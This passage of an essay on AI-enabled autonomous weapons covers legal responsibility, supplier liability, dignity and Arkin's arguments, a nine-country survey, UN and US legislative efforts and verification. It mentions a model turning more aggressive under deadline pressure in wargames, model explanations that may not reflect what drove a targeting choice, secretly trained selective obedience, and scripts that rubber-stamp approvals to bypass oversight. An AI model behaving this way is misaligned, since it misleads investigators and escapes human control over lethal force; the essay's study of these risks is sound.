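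The legal doctrine of command responsibility is harder to apply, because it makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, and a drone cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would usually have to charge the commander for her own decision to launch and prove what she knew. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) warns that these weapons could undermine the duty to supervise subordinates and so shield commanders from prosecution.

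Another reply is that the state can be held responsible. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. This reply denies the fifth premise, because Sparrow does not consider the state. It also requires reading "someone" in the first premise to include states as well as individuals. The advantage is that victims would not have to show which officer or engineer made the mistake.

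State responsibility is a useful addition to individual responsibility but a poor replacement for it, because a state cannot go to prison and a powerful one can often ignore a finding against it. The White House, for example, dismissed the UN body behind the findings on the Minab school strike. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) cites the Nuremberg tribunal's view that men, "not abstract entities", commit international crimes, and that the law works only by punishing individuals.

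*Just War and Robots' Killings* calls Sparrow's argument the most important against killer robots but rejects his first premise. It argues that respect for the enemy does not require an individual to answer for every death, and that the moral question is whether the weapons redistribute the risks of war fairly. This is plausible for accidents, but less so for the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example, whose families would hardly accept a fair distribution of risk as an explanation.

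These replies leave Sparrow's argument too weak to rule out every autonomous weapon. But they support a narrower rule, close to the tracing condition, that nobody should launch such a weapon unless some person understands it well enough to answer for it. In practice, the bigger danger may be that too many people share the responsibility. Heyns observes that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. An attack by a swarm could involve a commander, several reviewing officials, a software contractor and the supplier of the model, and each could blame the others.

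### What the supplier would answer for

Sparrow says little about companies, but he argues that a manufacturer who warns buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets is not responsible when it does. The responsibility passes to whoever uses the weapon anyway. If he is right, Amodei's public warning that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons would shift much of the blame for such an attack from Anthropic to the Pentagon.

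American law has a similar rule. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects under three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned of any danger that it knew about and the government did not. The supplier of a general language model may not qualify, because nobody can specify precisely how the model will respond to every prompt.

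A warning should not excuse a supplier for defects it concealed or test results it misrepresented. The warning also has to be specific enough to act on. A commander can plan around a warning that a model confuses launchers with cranes in snow, but not around a general notice that it may make mistakes.

Suppliers also take on more responsibility as they become more involved. A company that sells a general model and cannot see how the military uses it has contributed less to a wrongful attack than one that adapts the model for targeting or reduces its refusals on request. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the Pentagon decide how to use the model, so the Pentagon should bear most of the responsibility. A company that insisted on approving individual operations would have to accept part of the blame for the ones it approved.

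### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Some critics would object to autonomous attacks even if someone always answered for them and the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Heyns, a human-rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, distinguishes whether machines can target properly from whether they should have the power of life and death over people. He argues that full autonomy violates the right to dignity even if it would save many lives.

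Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for a ban, reaches the same conclusion from the nature of justice. Applying a law to a person means considering whether it fits the case, which he thinks only people can do. In his view, a person must weigh the reasons before a life is taken, even if a machine would get good results. Human Rights Watch adds that machines cannot understand the value of a life and that they reduce their targets to data points.

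Like an autonomous drone, an artillery shell does not understand the value of a life. Three soldiers might die in the same field, the first from a shell that a gunner fired because scouts had reported troops there, the second from a mine that engineers had laid a month earlier, and the third from a drone whose software recognised his uniform and rifle. The drone processes far more information about its victim than the shell or the mine does, so if the wrong lies in the weapon's lack of understanding, the drone seems no worse than they are.

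A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner understood what it meant to attack that field at that time and could have decided otherwise. This answer distinguishes artillery from the drone, but it doesn't distinguish mines from the drone, since nobody decided to kill the particular soldier who stepped on one. Sparrow accepts this, and thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

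Many governments have banned these mines, but mainly because they kill civilians, often years after a war. The ban therefore does not show that killing an enemy soldier with a mine violates his dignity. Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he still thinks it strong enough to support a ban. A reply to him, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

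The comparison with artillery suggests that the dignity argument depends on how specific the last human decision was. A drone that searches one field for ten minutes after a commander has inspected that field is close to artillery, while one that hunts for people across a province for two days is closer to a moving mine. The argument does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots at missiles, because Heyns's objection concerns force against people.

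A ban based on dignity could lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers would kill 20 civilians in a battle and machines only 10, the ban would result in ten more deaths, and those ten people might well have preferred the machines. Asaro proposes giving the better software to soldiers as an adviser. That would keep much of the benefit when soldiers have time to use the advice, but some of it could be lost if they overrule good advice. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons compromise dignity too, and recommends that critics not rely on this objection alone. That seems right, since the argument depends on a disputed idea of dignity, and following it would mean accepting deaths for the sake of that idea.

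### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He argues that soldiers commit atrocities and make mistakes because they are frightened, tired or vengeful, and that a machine, which is none of these, might obey the law of war better. Heyns, who opposes full autonomy, concedes that human compliance with that law is "appallingly low" and that any improvement would be significant.

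He gives the example of a soldier who meets a strange man and cannot tell whether the man is a fighter. The law requires the soldier to presume the man is a civilian, but a frightened soldier may shoot first. A ground robot could move closer and fire only if the man fired at it. Over many such encounters, this could save a great number of lives.

The argument holds only if the software can apply the law at least as well as soldiers do in the same circumstances. Heyns thinks this is most likely where the enemy wears uniforms and few civilians are present. It is much less likely in a guerrilla war, where fighters can often be recognised only by what they do. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because it relies on ideas such as good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. Public tests of error rates do not yet show whether any general model meets this condition.

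Arkin's argument also assumes that armies would program their robots to take risks to protect civilians. A robot's lack of fear helps civilians only if commanders are willing to lose the robot, and an army might instead program an expensive one to shoot first.

Even without emotions, a model can behave worse under pressure. In Payne's wargames, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Emotions such as pity can also restrain soldiers. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, partly by making killing routine, and that this erodes moral constraints.

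Asaro suggests remote control as a simpler way to get some of the benefit. It already takes soldiers out of danger, which should reduce their fear without handing the decision to a machine. This is a good argument where the radio link works, but remote control does less for operators who are tired or angry.

### Weapons that never refuse

Arkin is mainly concerned with soldiers who break the rules, but some of the worst crimes in war happen because soldiers follow orders. A machine without anger would carry out an order to massacre prisoners as reliably as a lawful order, unless someone had designed it to refuse.

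Another objection applies even if machines make no mistakes. Rulers who want to do something plainly unlawful, such as firing on peaceful protesters, need many people to carry it out, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, which soon collapsed. If weapons always obey, a ruler needs far fewer willing people. In a related point, Asaro writes that every layer of a military hierarchy has a responsible human who must judge whether force is appropriate.

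Suppose that each person who receives an unlawful order has a 5% chance of refusing it, independently of the others. If the order needs 200 soldiers, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. If four operators can carry it out with a swarm, the chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what their comrades do. One refusal rarely stops an operation, but it creates a witness and an example for others.

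Soldiers' refusal to obey often fails as a check on rulers. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the Chinese army replaced him and went ahead. Soldiers can also refuse lawful orders from an elected government, or take part in a coup against it. Still, uncertainty about whether the troops will obey can deter a ruler.

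Better technology strengthens this objection but not the one about reliability. The objection applies most clearly to weapons usable against people on a large scale, and hardly at all to missile defence. It also gives Anthropic's two limits a common basis, because mass surveillance once needed thousands of clerks and informers who could refuse the work or expose it, and with software it needs far fewer.

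A supplier could try to restore the check by training its model to refuse unlawful orders. Defenders of the Pentagon's position can reply that this would give an unelected company control of that check. Soldiers who refuse act on their own judgment and can face a court martial, whereas a few employees would decide how every copy of a model responds. If they made a mistake, every drone that used the model might refuse a lawful order at the same time. They could also secretly train the model to obey some leaders and not others.

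This is a strong reply to a company that wants its model to enforce the company's own policies. It is weaker if the model refuses only what the law already plainly forbids, because the company would not be choosing the standard. But the company would still have to train the model to apply that standard, and the model would often lack the facts to do so. A government could also have the refusals removed, or get around them by disguising the task.

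An AI's trained refusals are therefore a poor substitute for soldiers who can say no. Requiring several people in different parts of the government to authorise such weapons would be more dependable, because a ruler would still need their cooperation. The reply about unelected companies is no reason to abandon the check altogether.

### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people online in early 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. The table shows average ratings for three of these uses. The last column shows average agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

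| Country | Analysing satellite images for supply routes | Identifying targets for air strikes | Defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
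| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

In every country, the autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. People rated AI that identifies targets for air strikes much higher, although the target lists it produces raise serious problems of their own.

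Participants in every country agreed that machines should never make these decisions alone, yet in most countries they rated a system that does so slightly above the midpoint. The wording may explain part of this, because the question described a defence system attacking enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a machine deciding who lives. The averages also leave out participants who gave no rating for this system, who made up between 10% and 33% of the sample, depending on the country.

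Overall support for military AI depended most on whether people thought AI benefits society. Each extra point on the seven-point scale measuring that belief went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for a more favourable view of military force. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to overall support across the six uses, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous defence system. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals have it, though the survey cannot test this explanation.

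The sample excludes Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. The results are evidence of what people think, but a majority could be wrong about dignity or responsibility. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have drawn more opposition from people who object to autonomous killing on principle.

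## Rules that would bind governments

People in all nine surveyed countries tended to agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone, but no treaty forbids governments from building machines that do. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade in a forum where any one country can block a decision. The US Congress had drafted its own rules but had not enacted them by early December 2026.

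### The convention and its expert group

Governments discuss these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980. It has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The convention itself has few rules and works through separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A country that joins must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts.

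Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. The United States could stay out of a protocol it disliked, but it still has reasons to block one. Allies and courts could judge American weapons by the new standard, and allies that accepted the protocol might have to stay out of some joint operations.

The members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of government delegates, and later asked it to draft elements of an agreement. Nearly 130 countries approved the group's text in early September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group did not settle whether the eventual agreement should be binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

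The first part of the group's drafts prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because users cannot anticipate or control their effects. The second part permits other autonomous weapons under restrictions, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

The first part adds little, since the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC wants broader prohibitions that cover unpredictable autonomous weapons and any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack humans directly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'"). The ban on attacking humans would be new law, because an army may lawfully attack enemy soldiers with most other weapons.

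The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty, arguing that existing law already governs how armies fight. Its position hardened over the six months before the September meeting, a senior diplomat told Reuters, and Russia, India and Turkey supported it. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) also reports that Washington formally approached at least six countries to win support.

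The American argument is partly right, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. But these rules do not limit how long a weapon may search for targets or require anyone to be able to stop it. Governments have also agreed on specific rules before when general ones already existed. In 1995 the convention's members banned blinding lasers, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

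### The vote in New York

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, approved a resolution that calls for negotiations on autonomous weapons. It passed with 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

Such resolutions do not bind anyone. The vote shows that few governments openly oppose negotiations, but two of the largest military powers do. China's abstention fits what Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity. China claims to favour a binding agreement once conditions have matured, so it can support a treaty in principle without having to accept one soon.

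### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported the demand, but the session still had to adjourn.

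Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

The other proposals differed in timetable and legal force. The conference's chair suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding text. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that Britain, Germany and France proposed to negotiate an agreement and leave open whether it would be binding.

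The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years, as the chair wanted, and the agreement's legal force remains undecided, as the three European countries proposed. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the group will "elaborate" an agreement instead. It will also recommend whether the agreement should become a binding protocol.

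The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reported. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC considered the conference a missed opportunity.

The mandate does not rule out a treaty, as Nakamitsu says, but members will also need consensus to adopt one, so the countries that opposed it in November will have another chance to block it. The two years of talks end in late 2028, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Unless his administration changes its position or members extend the talks, guidelines are the most likely result.

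### Negotiating without the consensus rule

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as they did with landmines. The convention's members agreed only to a weak protocol on mines in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to draft a full ban on anti-personnel mines. They signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, and more than 160 countries joined. Another group of governments banned cluster munitions in 2008 in much the same way. The UN General Assembly can also start negotiations by a vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

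The October vote suggests that supporters could win a similar vote on autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. That treaty would still bind countries such as Austria and Brazil if they joined, and it might lead some buyers and suppliers to avoid the prohibited weapons.

A treaty without the main military powers can also lose members that feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia, which had never joined it. Countries near Russia would have a similar reason to leave a treaty banning autonomous weapons, particularly if Russian drones were already selecting their own targets.

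### What Congress might enact

In the United States, new rules are most likely to come through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The House and Senate drafted different versions for fiscal year 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is the more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association, it would make the existing requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" a matter of law and also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Covered systems would need:

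- human supervision, and a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough data for the people monitoring them
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The bill would also write the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The department's operational test office would have to check that systems work under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This would be a large new task for the office, whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two-thirds.

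The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and its bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The language on human judgment came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to write better rules, while letting it decide what those rules contain. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) quotes a section that would require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the policy would cover software for choosing targets and planning missions, and quotes Bryan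 Clark of the Hudson Institute calling the measure a "big change".

Published accounts of the two bills mention no provision that would protect or forbid suppliers' usage limits. The Senate version would still affect suppliers because it includes versions of both of Anthropic's limits. Besides its rules on weapons, it would ban using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). An "all lawful uses" clause does not cover uses that Congress has forbidden, so a company that had accepted the clause could object to such a use as a breach of contract.

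In early December, nobody outside the negotiations could tell which of these provisions had survived. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill had failed on 14 July, and the Senate has not taken it up since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees therefore negotiated a compromise. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. She names three measures on chip exports to China that the text will include but does not mention autonomous weapons.

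The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Supporters of his rules might therefore do better by waiting until next year than by accepting a weak compromise now, although Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for decades.

### Why a statute is harder to escape

The Pentagon can waive or rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, but the administration needs a majority in both chambers of Congress to change a statute. An order that violates a statute is unlawful, so an officer has a legal reason to refuse it. Military lawyers cannot approve such an order by changing department policy.

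Congress has not yet written the directive's rules into law, but the 2026 defence act requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving them. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and its expected duration, though the department may add a classified annex (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Because the department has 30 days to report, a short air campaign could be over before the committees learned of the waiver.

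A statute can still leave the Pentagon a great deal of freedom. If Congress required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", Pentagon officials would continue to decide what it means. A statute can also allow waivers. Congress passed a Russia sanctions bill in September 2026, and President Trump had already issued a waiver in Moscow's favour by that autumn, according to War on the Rocks.

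Enforcement is the bigger weakness. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has responded to parts of the 2026 defence act by claiming that Congress lacks authority to limit its power, or by openly refusing to follow congressional direction. Congress cannot arrest officials who disobey, so it has to use hearings, control of funding or impeachment. Control of funding is probably the most effective, because Congress can forbid the department to spend anything on a particular kind of weapon, and officials who knowingly overspend or misuse appropriated funds can face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act.

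### The European exclusion and the nuclear pledges

The European Union's comprehensive AI law exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European company that refused a military use would therefore have only its contract to rely on.

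Despite the exemption, a military supplier like Mistral that also sells its model to the public still has duties under the act, such as documenting how it trained the model. But the act does not restrict how the French army uses the model. The act's rules on human oversight, which apply to software that ranks job applicants, do not apply to software that the army uses to rank targets.

Governments have gone furthest in committing to human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge.

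These are political commitments, which a later leader could abandon. The Senate bill would give the American commitment legal force by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing the targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on that in June. A president could therefore approve a list of nuclear targets that software had drawn up, and would have the same difficulty checking it that officers have with conventional lists.

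### Would any of these rules forbid the swarm planner?

None of these rules would clearly forbid a language model that receives an order to clear a valley of air defences and chooses which vehicles its drones attack. The table gives the most likely reading of each.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it forbid the planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group's draft | Under discussion until 2028 | Only if users cannot anticipate and control its effects, or if it exceeds set limits |
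| ICRC's proposed bans | Proposal | Probably, as an unpredictable weapon |
| Senate defence bill | Not enacted; in negotiation | Not if people supervise the swarm and can stop it |
| House defence bill | Passed by the House; in negotiation | No, but the Pentagon would need a policy that covers it |
| EU AI Act | In force | No, because of the military exclusion |
| Nuclear pledges | Political commitments | No, unless it decides to use nuclear weapons |

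The Senate bill comes closest to a useful rule. It requires a means of intervention, which would probably rule out a swarm that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link, but allow one that stops. The bill also requires records, which the planner could provide by writing a reason for each target. But a language model's explanation may not match what determined its choice, so the record could look complete and still mislead an investigator.

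Small differences in definitions could decide whether a rule covers the planner. One U.S. Senate proposal, S.4697, covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Another, S.4656, covers those that can "select and engage" them. Under S.4656, the Pentagon could argue that the planner only selects and the drones only engage, so neither is an autonomous weapon. The "or" in S.4697 makes that argument harder, but it might also extend the rule to an ordinary guided missile, which engages its target without further help. A third proposal, S.4682, avoids part of the problem because its requirement for human judgment applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon operates.

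Other rules might not cover the planner because few people use it. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems still in development don't count. A planner that 200 officers use to direct thousands of drones would fall below that threshold.

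The nuclear pledges could also fail to prevent a conventional attack with nuclear consequences. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's system for detecting nuclear missiles. A planner with a broad order to destroy air defences might choose a similar radar without recognising its other purpose. Russia might then see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, even though nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

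### Checking a rule that an update can undo

Inspectors can enforce a limit on large missiles by counting launchers. But a drone that waits for human approval before attacking may look identical to one that does not, and an army could change one into the other with a software update.

The main difficulty for inspectors is that an army can change its drones' software between visits, not that it has so many drones. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has secretly given 500 of them software that lets them attack without human approval. If inspectors examined 59 drones at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500 (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). But the army could install the software on all 10,000 after the inspectors left and remove it before they returned.

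A software fingerprint would make this harder. It is a short number that a program computes from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different number. Inspectors could examine an approved version of the software, record its fingerprint and later compare it with the fingerprint of the software on drones in service. Manufacturers could also fit chips that run only software with the approved fingerprint. Both methods require access to the weapons, which armies are unlikely to give foreigners during a war.

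A matching fingerprint shows that the software is the same, but inspectors also need to know what it does. They can read a short program that keeps a drone from attacking until an officer sends approval, but they can't read a language model's billions of internal numbers the same way. An army that wants others to trust its approval step should therefore put that step in a separate, simple program between the model and the drones, rather than rely on training the model to wait.

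Even this design would not guarantee a human decision. An officer could write a script that approves every target as soon as the model proposes it, and the drones would accept the script's approvals as if a person had sent them. Inspectors who looked only at the drones' software would not find the script.

Records could reveal whether a script was approving targets in an officer's name. If the system stored the time of each approval and the officer who gave it, an auditor might find that one officer had approved 40 targets in a second. American auditors and congressional staff with security clearances can ask for such records, which makes a statute easier to check than a treaty. But they would have to examine the records themselves instead of relying on officials' own reports, which the GAO largely did in its survey of ten AI projects.

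Foreign governments would have to rely mainly on wreckage, intercepted signals and the pattern of attacks. If four operators' drones hit 40 moving vehicles within a minute of first detecting them, the operators had at most six seconds per target on average, which would be good evidence that nobody checked the targets carefully. The same speed against fixed targets would prove little, since an officer could have approved the list the day before.

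Some bans work reasonably well without inspections. Armies have largely obeyed the ban on blinding lasers, but they had little need for such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Autonomous drones are already useful wherever an enemy jams radio links, so armies would have a much stronger reason to break a ban on them than they had to break the ban on blinding lasers.

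A treaty could partly avoid the problem by limiting hardware that inspectors can see. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and carries a 20-minute battery can travel only about 33 kilometres, whatever software it runs. Limiting battery life would therefore restrict how far and how long a drone could search, and an army would have to physically modify every drone to evade the limit. Such a rule would reduce the harm from a drone that attacks without approval but would not ensure that a person approved the attack.
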